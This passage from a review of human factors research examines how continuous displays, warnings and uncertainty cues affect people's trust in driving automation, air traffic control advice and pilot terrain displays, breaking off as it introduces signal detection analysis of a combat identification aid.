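Lee and colleagues emphasise the top row, where drivers' confidence with the bar was unrelated to their accuracy. A driver who can't tell her good judgements from her bad ones is in most danger when the lane is unsafe. But the bar did better than Yield when the lane was safe. People using the bar were also generally accurate, and a correlation can be low because people are nearly always right and their accuracy varies little. With an average of only six people per display, these differences could easily change in a larger study.

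Lee and colleagues call this match "calibration", but in the terms used for trust, a correlation is closer to "resolution". The confidence was also in the drivers' own judgements rather than in any automation.

The Yield display improved drivers' accuracy and confidence in the second experiment, but not all the ecological displays did. Later accounts can make the results sound more favourable. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* (Ma, Li and Zuo, 2024) cites the experiments as proof that an ecological display can improve both accuracy and confidence. Ma and colleagues applied the method to warnings projected into the driver's view of the road, and judged their design by mental workload and response time.

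### Showing which car the system is following

A triangle that shows the gap to the car ahead works only if the radar is tracking the same car that the driver has in mind. If a motorcycle pulls in between the two cars and the radar is still tracking the car beyond it, the cruise control will accelerate towards the motorcycle when that car accelerates. The driver can see the motorcycle, but only a display of the automation's state can show her that the system has not detected it.

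In *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers*, Stanton, Dunoyer and Leatherland compared three displays for a cruise control that could bring a car to a complete stop. A plain icon lit up when the system was following something. A second icon also flashed red whenever the system picked up a new vehicle. The third drew the radar's field of view and highlighted the tracked vehicle's position continuously, as Seppelt and Lee had recommended. Twelve Jaguar employees drove with each display on a test track. In a separate test with the car parked, they had to identify which of several moving objects the system had picked up.

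Drivers noticed more changes of target with the radar picture than with either icon, a clear improvement in their understanding of what the automation was doing. But they also rated the radar picture as more demanding, and it did not make them respond faster on the track. They probably reacted to the feel of the car braking, which was the same with every display. The picture was also in the middle of the dashboard, further from the road than the icons, which may explain some of the extra demand. Stanton and colleagues thus found a demand on attention that did not appear in the restaurant task, so designers can't assume that drivers can follow continuous information without extra effort.

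Neither experiment measured whether seeing more of the system changed how much drivers trusted it. *Driver Acceptance of Connected, Automation-Assisted Cruise Control* (Federal Highway Administration, 2018) reports a simulator study that did collect trust ratings. It compared ordinary adaptive cruise control with a connected version that also received data by radio from the car ahead, and so behaved less erratically when the radar lost that car on a bend. Drivers trusted the connected version more, which shows that they could tell the two apart. The study also compared three displays. The first showed whether the system was on, the second whether it was tracking a car, and the third which car it was tracking. Drivers looked at the second and third displays only about 2% of the time, and never for longer than 0.73 seconds at once.

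The researchers predicted that fuller displays would increase trust and use. But if a system loses track of cars on bends, a display that shows this might rightly lower drivers' trust on bends and raise it on straight roads, leaving their average trust unchanged. A single rating at the end of a drive would not show these changes.

Researchers can ask drivers about their trust more often. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a simulator study of automated driving, drivers rated their trust aloud eight times per drive on a scale from 1 to 7, at moments chosen partly by the time since the automation last failed. Asking the same question at each stage of the traffic and rain periods in Seppelt and Lee's experiment could have shown whether trust fell as the cruise control approached its limits and rose again as it recovered. Drivers could also have answered it with the system switched off, when their behaviour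 reveals least about how much they trust it.

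## Continuous sight and sound: keeping drivers informed of automation's state

In 2006, Seppelt and Lee put a yellow triangle on a dashboard, but it could help drivers only while they were looking at it. The triangle froze when the radar lost the car ahead, and a driver watching the road could easily miss that, whereas she would have heard a sound wherever she was looking.

In her 2009 dissertation, Seppelt combined continuous visual feedback with continuous sound. She hypothesized that drivers would understand adaptive cruise control better, and that their trust in it would be better calibrated, if they could follow how close it was to its limits. She modelled how a driver's understanding of the system affects failures in using it, worked out what feedback a driver needs while multitasking, and then assessed the benefits and drawbacks of giving that feedback through visuals and sound.

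*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) reports two experiments on these costs and benefits, with 48 drivers in a fixed-base simulator. The first compared cruise control that gave discrete warnings with cruise control that continuously showed its state relative to its operating limits. The second compared continuous displays that were visual, auditory or both.

Drivers with continuous feedback relied on the cruise control more appropriately than drivers with warnings. They responded proactively to failures more often and understood the system better. The combined display did best of the three. But if each driver in the second experiment used only one display, there were at most 16 drivers per display, so this ranking is less certain than the overall advantage of continuous feedback.

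Warnings are a tougher comparison than the one in 2006, when the other group had no display. But a warning at the limit doesn't tell drivers how near the limit was beforehand, so the two groups still had different information. The experiment therefore tested the effect of that extra information as well as the effect of how it was presented.

Seppelt and Lee recommend continuous feedback to promote appropriate understanding and trust. They report benefits in reliance and understanding, which are good reasons to expect better trust but are not measures of it. For example, a driver may know exactly when her cruise control will fail and still feel uneasy while it is working well.

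### What a picture or a sound can carry

Seppelt describes her contribution as giving drivers purpose, process and performance information in one display, by showing how the situation and the automation's characteristics together affect what the automation can do. In a hypothetical example, the cruise control could make a quiet hum while the dashboard shows a small picture of the car ahead.

| Kind of information | In the picture | In the sound |
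|---|---|---|
| Performance: how well the system is coping | A bar grows as the system uses more of its braking power | The hum rises in pitch |
| Process: what the system depends on | The car disappears when the radar loses it | The hum breaks up |
| Purpose: what designers built it for | A line marks its braking limit, well short of the car's full power | No direct equivalent |

Purpose is the hardest of the three to put into a continuous signal because it doesn't change from moment to moment. If the pitch climbs only when traffic brakes hard, a driver may gradually infer that the system is meant for steady following and not for emergencies. She would learn this sooner from a sentence in the manual, though she might not remember it when the car ahead brakes.

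### Two reasons to use sound

Sound is practical because it leaves drivers' eyes free. Lee and See also suggested that sound might influence the affective process, the emotional route to trust, better than pictures do.

The second idea makes some sense. The paper-mill operator Zuboff interviewed had judged his boiler partly by its sound, and felt uncomfortable without it. Drivers may lose something similar. Seppelt and Victor (2016), in *Potential Solutions to Human Factors Challenges in Road Vehicle Automation*, note that automation can remove cues of touch, hearing and sight that people have when they work by hand, and that people then find it hard to follow what the automation is doing. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, likewise trace many problems to changes in the type and extent of feedback. If people get their feel for a machine partly from its noise, an informative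 noise might restore some of that feel in an automated car.

The 2019 experiments did not test this idea. They added a second channel, which can help simply by giving the driver another chance to notice a change. Suppose she notices 60% of important changes in a picture and 70% in a sound, each independently of the other. With both, she misses 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the changes and notices 88%, even if the sound has no effect on her feelings.

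To test Lee and See's suggestion, researchers would have to present the same information as a picture and as a sound, and make sure drivers noticed both equally often. They could then compare trust ratings and a measure of emotion, such as the slight sweating that Bechara and Damasio's healthy gamblers showed before risky choices. They would also need to vary how well the cruise control worked, as in any fair test of a display.

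In *Continuous auditory feedback on the status of adaptive cruise control*, 23 truck drivers on real roads heard continuous sounds that conveyed the status of cruise control, their position in the lane and the gap to the vehicle ahead, both separately and together. The researchers designed the sounds to blend with the engine and the wind. They reasoned that continuous sounds are more natural than beeps, which can annoy drivers who hear them often.

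The drivers found the sounds easy to understand. They considered the lane sound somewhat useful, but saw no use in the sounds for cruise control and headway. Overall, they preferred a silent cabin and disliked the idea of constant extra sounds.

This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, because a sound can help drivers rely on a system better even if they dislike the sound. But it complicates the affective argument. If sound affects people's feelings, it can also irritate them. A driver annoyed by the hum may come to distrust a cruise control that works well, or switch it off to get some quiet. Her distrust would then depend on the sound design rather than on what the automation can do.

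### The case for warnings

Seppelt and Lee want designers to inform drivers instead of merely alerting them. They object that warnings leave drivers unaware of how close the system is to its limits. The braking formula from the previous section shows what drivers miss. Suppose a driver is 37.5 metres behind the car ahead, her cruise control can brake at up to 2.75 metres per second squared (0.28 g), and a warning sounds when avoiding a collision requires harder braking. The table gives four separate moments at this gap.

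| Closing speed | Braking needed | Share of the system's limit | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.33 m/s² | 12% | Silent |
| 10 m/s | 1.33 m/s² | 48% | Silent |
| 14 m/s | 2.61 m/s² | 95% | Silent |
| 15 m/s | 3.00 m/s² | 109% | Sounds |

With the warning alone, a driver can't tell the first moment from the third, although the two are very different. The warning lets her distinguish two levels of capability, "coping" and "not coping", whereas a continuous display lets her distinguish as many as she can see or hear, which allows her trust finer resolution. The continuous display also lets her get ready in the third row.

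But she may not need finer resolution. If she only has to act in the fourth row, a warning that reliably makes her act there takes none of her attention in the other three.

Seppelt and Victor cite a trial, in ordinary traffic, of adaptive cruise control combined with forward-collision warnings. Drivers using the combined system braked harshly less often than under manual control, and less often followed another vehicle at under half a second's headway, even though they spent more time on other tasks and looked away from the road more. Because the trial compared the combined system with manual driving, the improvement may have come from the cruise control rather than the warnings.

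The length of the warning affects how well drivers take over. Seppelt and Victor describe a simulator study by Gold and colleagues, in which an automated car alerted drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an accident in their lane. Five seconds was enough to avoid a collision, but with the shorter warning drivers checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less, and braked when steering would have been better. A warning of this length makes sense in level 3 automation, where the driver may stop watching the road until the car asks her to take over. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching because the system can hand back control without notice. Seppelt and Victor say that a window of five to seven seconds is not feasible at this level.

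This is a good argument for keeping a level 2 driver continuously informed, although a continuous display, like a warning, fails when the radar fails.

Designers can use both sight and sound. *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 96 papers selected from nearly 14,000 search results, with a focus on how cars prompt drivers to take over. The review found that alerts using more than one sense are common, useful and effective. It also compiled 17 guidelines from earlier reviews, including one to provide continuous feedback on the system's state, provided it does not distract the driver. The guidelines recommend sound for getting attention, especially in urgent situations, and pictures for richer information that drivers can take in at their own pace. Seppelt, by contrast, uses sound for continuous information as well.

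In *Designing An Informative Interface for Transfer of Control*, 42 people drove a level 2 car through seven scenarios with one of three dashboards. Telling drivers by sight and sound to take back control made them more aware of the situation, and adding information about the shape of the road ahead could further improve how they took over. This added information was about the road rather than the automation, which suggests that some of what helps drivers take over has little to do with trust.

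### Showing drivers the car's uncertainty

At a 2015 symposium, more than 100 specialists narrowed 60 research questions about automated vehicles to five. According to Seppelt and Victor, one of the five was whether and how to tell drivers how confident the automation is in its decisions. Another was how to show its boundaries and how quickly it is approaching them. Seppelt had offered an answer to the latter question six years earlier, but the specialists evidently did not consider it settled.

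An uncertainty display shows the driver the system's estimate of how likely it is to cope. A designer can provide this information about capability without analysing the constraints of driving. The experiments below therefore test one part of Lee and See's proposal, but not ecological interface design as a whole.

Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019), in *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*, describe an earlier experiment in which a face with an uncertain expression and hand gestures appeared when the automation became less confident. Drivers who saw it were more likely than a control group to recognise that the automation could fail. Gaspar and colleagues count this among the evidence that showing uncertainty continuously helps people calibrate their trust. But the face appeared only when the system became uncertain, so it worked more like a mild early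 warning than a continuous display. Recognising that the automation could fail also doesn't establish calibrated trust, because a driver who distrusted the car on every road would recognise this too.

The face is nevertheless a more direct attempt than most displays to suit the way people form trust. *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019) compares automated cars with human drivers. A passenger relaxes beside an old friend she knows drives safely, but keeps a close eye on a visibly anxious young stranger. A worried face on the dashboard draws on the same reaction. Unlike the formal portraits that made research articles seem more trustworthy, its expression changes with what the automation can do. Researchers would have to compare the face with a plain gauge that changes at the same moments to find out whether the human form adds anything.

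Kunze's first display also showed uncertainty in a human-like form, in the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel. In a simulator, it helped drivers calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation. But they glanced more often at what they were monitoring and felt that they were working harder. For someone who wants to read or answer messages while the car drives, this removes part of the reason for having the automation.

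He then designed a peripheral display, which lets drivers notice changes without looking directly at it. He compared it with the first display in another simulator study, using eye tracking, ratings of trust and workload, and measures of driving. The peripheral display reduced monitoring effort, and the trust and driving data indicated that the benefits of showing uncertainty remained.

Muir and Moray found that people monitor automation less when they trust it more, so the eye-tracking result alone might mean only that drivers had become complacent. The trust and driving data make that explanation less likely. This comparison is also more informative about format than the 2019 cruise-control experiments, because both of Kunze's displays conveyed uncertainty and differed mainly in how they did so. However, an unfamiliar signal can be easier to understand in a short study, just after it has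 been explained, than in everyday driving months later.

Kunze also tried showing uncertainty in more functional detail. In principle, this should make drivers' trust more functionally specific. For example, they might trust the car's speed control but not its steering when lane markings are worn. He concluded that designers who add such detail should pay particular attention to drivers' workload. To limit that workload, he designed a display concept superimposed on the driver's view, and had people sort visual variables by how much uncertainty they seemed to express. People consistently ordered changes of hue and animations from low to high uncertainty. This suggests that drivers could read such a display, but does not yet show that it would make their trust in the car more appropriate.

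### A confidence bar and its limits

Gaspar and colleagues tested a simpler display with 60 drivers aged 25 to 40. All the drivers saw a green road symbol while the automation was on, and a red steering wheel with an audible warning when they had to take over. One group had only these signals, a second also had a "confidence bar", and a third had the bar and additional sound.

The bar was full and green while the system's certainty of keeping its lane was high. Five seconds before the takeover request, as the system began to lose track of a lane line, the bar shortened and turned yellow, and the right-hand line disappeared from the road symbol. At the request, when the car had drifted onto the shoulder, the bar dropped to its minimum and turned red.

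Although Gaspar and colleagues call this feedback continuous, it has three steps. In practice, it differs from the warning alone mainly by letting drivers learn of the problem five seconds sooner. If drivers with the bar took over faster, those five seconds could be the entire reason. Drivers could also have missed the earlier signal because they were distracted by a trivia game, which could earn them up to $15 on top of their $35 payment if they did well.

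Unlike most others, this experiment included a silent failure and a false alarm, as well as the automation dropping out with a warning. The silent failure can reveal drivers who trust the bar too readily.

Gaspar and colleagues expected drivers with the fuller displays to respond faster and give higher trust ratings. The expectation about trust has the same weakness as the prediction in the Federal Highway Administration's study, because a display that reveals failures should sometimes lower trust. Gaspar and colleagues emphasise in their summary of the results how complex it is to re-engage a distracted driver, and do not claim there that the fuller displays were better.

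Even if a driver reads the bar perfectly, their trust can only be as accurate as the car's estimate of its own ability. Anna's driving aid is right 95% of the time in dry weather and 60% of the time in rain, while her trust in it was 80% in dry weather and 75% in rain. Suppose the aid now displays its confidence and she adopts the figure it shows.

| | Dry: Anna's error | Rain: Anna's error | Average error |
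|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence display | 15 points too low | 15 points too high | 15 points |
| Display shows 95% in the dry, 60% in rain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Display shows 95% in all weather | 0 | 35 points too high | 17.5 points |

If the aid detects that rain has blurred its camera, the display solves the driver's problem completely. If it doesn't, the display still helps her in dry weather, but in the rain she overtrusts the aid by 35 points, more than twice as much as before.

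The bar gives the driver no way to discover this, because it shows a conclusion without the evidence for it. The vanishing line on the road symbol is more useful because she can look through the windscreen and check whether the real line is still there. If the symbol shows a line where the road has none, she has caught an error that the system has not detected.

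## Air traffic control and the cockpit: checking advice against visible limits

An air traffic controller works from a radar screen and cannot see the aircraft, so she cannot check a computer's advice to turn one the way a driver can check a lane symbol against the road. The solution space diagram, an ecological display developed by researchers at Delft University of Technology, can give her another way to judge the advice. It shows which headings and speeds would bring one aircraft too close to another.

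Controllers have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The diagram deals with the horizontal distance and appears as a ring around the aircraft the controller has selected. Direction from the centre stands for heading and distance from the centre for speed, so two circles mark the slowest and fastest speeds the aircraft can fly. A line from the centre shows its present heading and speed. Each nearby aircraft adds a triangular forbidden zone. If the end of the line lies inside a zone, the two aircraft will pass within 5 nautical miles of each other unless one changes heading or speed.

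### Deriving a forbidden zone

Bijsterbosch (2015), in a master's thesis at Delft, describes how to construct a zone in two steps. Suppose aircraft B is 50 miles due east of aircraft A. The first step treats B as if it were standing still and considers only A's velocity relative to B, which is A's velocity minus B's. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B, and then the two lines from A that just touch it. If the relative velocity points between these lines, A will enter the circle. Each line meets a radius of the circle at a right angle, so the angle θ between it and the direct line from A to B satisfies

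sin θ = 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1

and θ is about 5.7°. The forbidden zone therefore spans 5.7° on each side of the direct line. At 20 miles it would span 14.5° on each side, and at 10 miles 30°, so a wide triangle means a close aircraft.

A controller cannot tell a pilot to fly a relative velocity, so the second step adds B's velocity back. This shifts the triangle without turning it and puts its tip at B's heading and speed. The controller can now compare the triangle directly with A's heading and speed. Suppose B is flying north at 300 knots and A is flying at 400 knots. The table shows what happens when A flies each of four headings, measured clockwise from north.

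| A's heading | Direction of relative velocity | Closest distance to B |
|---|---|---|
| 35° | 6.9° north of the direct line | 6.0 miles |
| 36° | 5.7° north | 5.0 miles |
| 45° | 3.5° south | 3.0 miles |
| 50° | 8.0° south | 6.9 miles |

At this speed, every heading between about 36° and 47° leads to a conflict. If A is on a heading of 45°, the controller can turn it left by ten degrees to pass ahead of B or right by five to pass behind. The diagram leaves that choice to her. She can also use it to check a computer's advice by seeing whether the recommended heading lies in open space.

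### Diagnosing faulty advice

Radar doesn't supply all the data the diagram needs, so the diagram's designers expect to get the rest from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast data such as their position and speed. Field studies have found ADS-B positions up to 7.5 miles from the radar positions. Delayed or missed messages usually cause the error, so the reported position tends to lie behind the real aircraft. The radar screen then shows the aircraft in one place while its forbidden zone points to another. With a 7.5-mile error, the zone for an aircraft 20 miles away that is crossing the line of sight at right angles would be about 21° out of place. At 50 miles it would be only about 8.5° out, which is hard to see.

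An error in an aircraft's reported position can open a false gap. When two aircraft fly one behind the other, their forbidden zones may overlap and leave no room to pass between them. If one aircraft reports a position too far back, its zone moves and a gap appears. A computer that uses the same data may then recommend flying through that gap.

Clark Borst and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would catch advice of this kind. Their 16 participants were students and staff at Delft who already knew the diagram, but none had worked as controllers. All could open the diagram for any aircraft. For half of them, clicking on a zone also highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and moving the mouse over an aircraft highlighted its zone.

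This experiment comes closer to a fair test of format than most experiments on process plants and cars. The group without links could in principle work out the same connections, because a zone opens towards its aircraft and its width indicates the aircraft's distance. The group with links didn't have to work this out, which is difficult when many zones overlap.

Each participant completed four measured runs, two with orderly streams of traffic and two with traffic crossing from many directions. In one run of each kind, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 miles behind its true one. Participants received four pieces of advice in each run, and three of the four were wrong in the runs with this fault. They had 30 seconds to inspect each piece of advice, rate how far they agreed with it, and accept or reject it. If they did nothing, the computer carried it out. The experimenters had written all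 the advice in advance but told participants that a computer generated it.

Participants counted as having diagnosed the fault only if they named the aircraft and explained, while thinking aloud, that its reported position lagged behind. The group with links did this significantly more often in the disorderly traffic (*p* = 0.046), but not in the orderly traffic. An earlier analysis by Bijsterbosch, which required only that participants identify the right aircraft, found an advantage for the group with links in both kinds of traffic.

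The advantage did not carry over clearly to what people did with the advice. Bijsterbosch gives these figures for how often each group accepted faulty advice:

| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Orderly traffic | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Disorderly traffic | 21 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

In the runs without a fault, the two groups rejected about the same amount of good advice, 8 and 9 pieces out of 64. The group with links therefore appears to have been better at telling faulty advice from good, but the difference in how much faulty advice the groups rejected was not statistically significant. It also depended heavily on two people who rejected almost all the faulty advice and must account for about half of their group's 19 rejections. Both often started from a zone and clicked to find its aircraft. Most of the group preferred to move the mouse over one aircraft after another, which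 takes longer when traffic is scattered.

Even with the links, participants accepted 60% of the faulty advice, partly because of the simulation's rules. Participants could not control an aircraft until the computer had given advice about it, but after that they could steer it themselves, whichever button they had pressed. Many therefore pressed "accept", which was the upper button, and then steered the aircraft as they liked. Only six of the 16 checked the advice and then decided on its merits, as the experimenters had intended. Others noticed that something was wrong but wrongly thought the aircraft was off to one side of its reported track. That would make the advice inefficient rather than unsafe, so they accepted it and adjusted the route afterwards.

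Acceptance in this experiment is therefore a poor measure of reliance and a worse measure of trust. The agreement ratings are better, although they concern a single piece of advice rather than the system. Participants agreed less with advice in runs with a fault, as they should have (*p* = 0.019), but the links did not significantly widen this gap. In orderly traffic, participants with links gave lower ratings whether or not there was a fault, which looks like general scepticism rather than finer resolution. Participants with links also took longer to respond and opened more diagrams in the orderly run with a fault, although Borst and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

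Borst and colleagues suggest that the links showed people more ways to solve a conflict, which gave them more reasons to prefer their own solution to the computer's. Participants with links used more speed changes, for example, and some became frustrated when they saw that moving a different aircraft would work better but that they could not control it. A display of constraints can help a controller see that advice is wrong, but it can also lead her to reject sound advice because she sees an alternative she prefers.

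### Advice that resembles the controller's own solution

Strategic conformance is the match between how a person would solve a problem and how a machine appears to solve it. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested its effect on 16 professional controllers. They first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts. Later they presented some of these solutions to the same controller as advice from a computer, disguising the traffic so that the controller would not recognise it. Controllers accepted this advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster than they did with advice that differed from their own solutions.

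According to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's description of the follow-up project, controllers rejected 61 of 256 pieces of advice (23.8%) that replayed their own solutions. TU Delft suggests that controllers may solve the same conflict differently on different days, or may dislike advice from any source, including a colleague. In simulations with 14 controllers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn later examined consistency, the supposed source of the advice and how the interface presented it, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

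Lee and See's analogical process could explain the effect of similarity: a controller sees the computer act as a competent controller would, classes it as competent and trusts it accordingly. Reasoning could also produce the effect, because a controller who has already worked out a solution can check matching advice at once but has to think through the consequences of different advice. Or she might accept matching advice regardless of trust, because it saves her a few clicks on what she was about to do anyway.

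Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one group of controllers a series of matching solutions and another group non-matching ones, then giving both groups a conflict too complicated for them to solve in the time available. If the first group was more willing to accept the computer's answer to that conflict, similarity would have changed their trust in the computer. If similarity only saved effort, the two groups should respond alike.

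Advice that matches a controller's own solution is more likely to be right if it comes from an independent source. Suppose a controller and a computer each solve 900 of 1,000 conflicts correctly, and each conflict has one right answer. If their errors are independent, both are right about 810 times and both are wrong about 10 times. Even if half of those joint errors are identical, the two agree about 815 times and are right in 810 of them, or 99.4%. But if the computer replays the controller's own solutions and she is perfectly consistent, they agree all 1,000 times and are right in only 900, so a match gives her no new evidence that her solution is right.

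Personalising advice therefore weakens the cue that makes people accept it, which is its match with their own solution. The cue can also be weaker when the person and the computer use the same data. In the 2017 experiment, a participant who planned a route from the faulty diagram could have picked the same false gap as the computer, and the match would have reassured her. The example simplifies real air traffic control, where a conflict usually has several safe solutions. A mismatch there is weak evidence of an error, so a controller who rejects every unfamiliar solution will reject some good ones.

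### Machine-learned advice in the MAHALO project

The 2013 study used replays in place of a computer that had learned a controller's habits. MAHALO, a European research project, set out to build such a computer. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022), by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data.

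Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six situations repeated six times. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- *personal* advice imitated the individual controller
- *group* advice came from a neural network trained on the controllers' solutions, which it received as images of the solution space diagram
- *optimised* advice came from a separate learning system that ignored what controllers preferred, and aimed to keep aircraft apart with the least deviation from their routes

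The project had too little data to train a reliable network for each controller, so the researchers derived the personal advice themselves from patterns in each controller's solutions. Only the other two kinds of advice came from machine learning.

They also varied how much the display explained. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the recommended heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest added text that explained the solution and gave the target distance between the aircraft as they passed. Four to six weeks after the first session, each controller worked through every combination of advice and explanation in two traffic situations. The table shows which advice the controllers agreed with most.

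| Site and situation | Advice with the highest agreement | Distance the optimised advice aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | 6.6 miles |
| Italy, B | Depended on the level of explanation | 7.7 miles |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised, ahead of group | 10.7 miles |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group, ahead of optimised | 10.5 miles |

The results from Sweden broadly support the 2013 finding, but the first Italian result appears to contradict it. Controllers there also rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice designed to imitate them. The personal advice was based on only six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart the aircraft passed. This inconsistency supports one of the suggested reasons why controllers in the earlier study rejected their own solutions.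 It also means that the "personal" advice in MAHALO often reflected a controller's individual preferences only weakly.

The intended passing distance mattered more. Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site by how closely their usual passing distance matched the one in the optimised advice. Those with a closer match generally responded more favourably to the advice. In the second Italian situation, with the full explanation on screen, the typical controller in the closer group left the distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by about 2.6 miles.

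The researchers had expected fuller explanations to make controllers more favourable to the advice. They found no significant overall effect, and any trend was towards less favourable views. They attribute this to the text making it easier for controllers to see how the computer's margin differed from their own. A controller who likes to leave 7 miles can't easily tell from a heading line that the computer's solution leaves 10.5, but she can read the figure in the text. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help people decide whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding need not increase acceptance.

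That conclusion fits Lee and See's advice to aim for appropriate trust. But the experiment could show only whether acceptance followed controllers' preferences, because the researchers varied whose solution the advice resembled and did not deliberately include unsafe advice. All the optimised solutions aimed for more than the required 5 miles, so there was no dangerous error for controllers to find in the diagram. A controller who reduced 10.5 miles to 7 was changing the solution for taste or efficiency. The official project report on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, lists trust among the outcomes the project meant to study, but the seven measures in the 2022 paper do not include a trust rating.

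Westin and colleagues also conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. Given the Italian results, the evidence better supports a narrower claim, that controllers prefer advice with a margin close to their own. The researchers suggest letting controllers adjust the margin while the computer optimises the rest. This would remove a common reason for disagreement without training the computer to copy a controller's mistakes, so a match between its solution and the controller's would still carry some information.

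### Flying close to the displayed limit

A controller's preferred margin protects against events that neither she nor the computer predicted. Critics of ecological displays worry that people will stop keeping such margins once they can see exactly where the limit is.

Studies of pilots give this worry some support. A synthetic vision display draws a three-dimensional picture of the ground ahead behind the usual flight instruments. In *Ecological Synthetic Vision Display*, Borst, Mulder and van Paassen (2009) added overlays that showed what the terrain meant for the aircraft, such as whether it could climb over a ridge. With the overlays, pilots were more aware of their situation and made better decisions in unanticipated events than with a display that told them what to do. The same researchers later tested such a display in *Design and Simulator Evaluation of an Ecological Synthetic Vision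 Display* (2010). But pilots in that experiment routinely flew closer to the ground than the minimum clearance allowed, according to Comans (2017) in *Visualizing Rules, Regulations, and Procedures in Ecological Information Systems*.

A pilot who aims to clear a ridge by 100 feet will survive if everything works, but she will be in trouble if an engine fails during the climb or if the terrain database puts the ridge 150 feet too low. The second danger is a form of overtrust, because her margin is enough only if the display is accurate to within 100 feet. The display shows the ridge as a sharp edge, which gives her no reason to doubt its position.

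Comans argues that the fault lay in what the designers chose to show. He distinguishes causal constraints, which come from physics (such as a mountain), from intentional constraints, which come from rules, procedures and people's aims (such as a minimum safe altitude). The terrain display showed how steeply the aircraft could climb and where the mountain was, but not the minimum safe altitude. Pilots flew up to the physical limit they could see.

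He proposes showing both kinds of constraint and making them look different. A display that showed only the rules would be safer on an ordinary day but could leave a pilot with too few options in an emergency. If an engine fails, she may need to fly over a noise-restricted area, but she must still avoid a radio mast. She can make that judgement only if the display shows her which limits she can break.

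*Risk Perception in Ecological Information Systems* (Comans, Borst and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea with 16 professional pilots, who had to escape four terrain conflicts in a simulator. They flew with the earlier display and with a version that also drew the minimum safe altitude as a layer above the terrain. With the added layer, they cleared the terrain by a wider margin and complied better with the minimum safe altitude. In difficult conflicts, they used the layer to decide which way to turn and when to stop turning. In easy ones, they used it to minimize their detour and fuel use while staying above the minimum.

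So the pilots still flew close to a limit, but the display gave them a safer one. This is an improvement because the minimum safe altitude leaves room for an engine failure or an inaccurate map. But it makes their safety depend on where the rule-makers set that altitude. The result also does not show whether the pilots doubted the terrain picture any more than before.

A second test was less successful. Comans had eight experienced pilots and eight students resolve conflicts with both terrain and other aircraft, using a side view of the flight path. Half of them used a version that showed the physical limits separately from the rules. Their routes varied less, but they did not clear the terrain by a wider margin. They also did not enter the protected zone around other aircraft more often, which was a possible risk of showing them that only a much smaller area within it is physically dangerous.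 Comans attributes the lack of a clear benefit mainly to too little training and to scenarios that rarely called for the extra information, and he says the study needed more participants. These reasons are plausible, but only one experiment supports the remedy.

The solution space diagram already displays a rule, because its forbidden zones are based on the 5-mile requirement and not on the size of the aircraft. A controller who steers an aircraft to the edge of a zone is therefore still miles from a collision, but a small disturbance may be enough to break the rule. In the example with aircraft A and B, a heading of 35° for A lies just outside the zone and leaves 6 miles between them. If the wind or a rounding error puts A on a track of 36°, the separation falls to the required minimum of 5 miles.

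Klomp, Borst and colleagues (2014) raised this concern about a related display for controllers who plan whole flight paths. From earlier results, they suspected that showing the constraints might reduce the system's ability to absorb ordinary variation. They developed a measure of how well a planned path would withstand random disturbances, and calculated it for pairs of aircraft crossing at different angles. The measure captured information that the display did not show, and they propose adding it so that a controller could tell a path that barely avoids a conflict from one that would still be safe if the aircraft drifted. They tested the measure on simulated aircraft without controllers, so we don't yet know whether people would use the information to keep larger margins.

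## Target identification and uncrewed vehicles: the effect of information and the effect of format

Most of the experiments in plants, cars and cockpits changed a display's information and format at the same time. Target identification researchers have come closer to separating the two by showing people an aid's reliability in different formats. Their displays show how reliable the aid is but leave out the constraints of the work, so they are not full applications of ecological interface design. The results are therefore more relevant to Lee and See's proposal about trust than to Vicente and Rasmussen's method.

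### An aid that can recognise only friends

A soldier who sees an armed figure has to decide whether to shoot. One device built to help sends a laser signal from the soldier's rifle, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. An answer identifies a friend, but if there is no answer, the figure may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Soldiers seem to find it hard to judge how much to infer from the lack of an answer. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian experiments on simulated versions of the aid, including work that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published in 2009.

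The experimenters scored reliance using signal detection theory, which describes such decisions in terms of sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well a participant can tell enemies from friends, and response bias is how readily she shoots when unsure. Counting how often she shoots after a silence would not be enough to measure reliance, since she may have recognised an enemy uniform herself.

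An invented example shows how the theory identifies the right amount of reliance. Leave civilians out, and suppose each figure gives the soldier an impression of hostility that can be put on a scale. Friends average 0 and enemies average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. She shoots whenever the impression passes a threshold. The gap of 2 is her sensitivity, and the threshold reflects her response bias. If shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad, the threshold that gives the fewest errors is

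best threshold = 1 + ½ × ln(share of friends ÷ share of enemies)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the shares are those among figures that do not answer.

| Enemies among silent figures | Best threshold | Enemies she shoots | Friends she shoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 67% | 0.65 | 91% | 26% |
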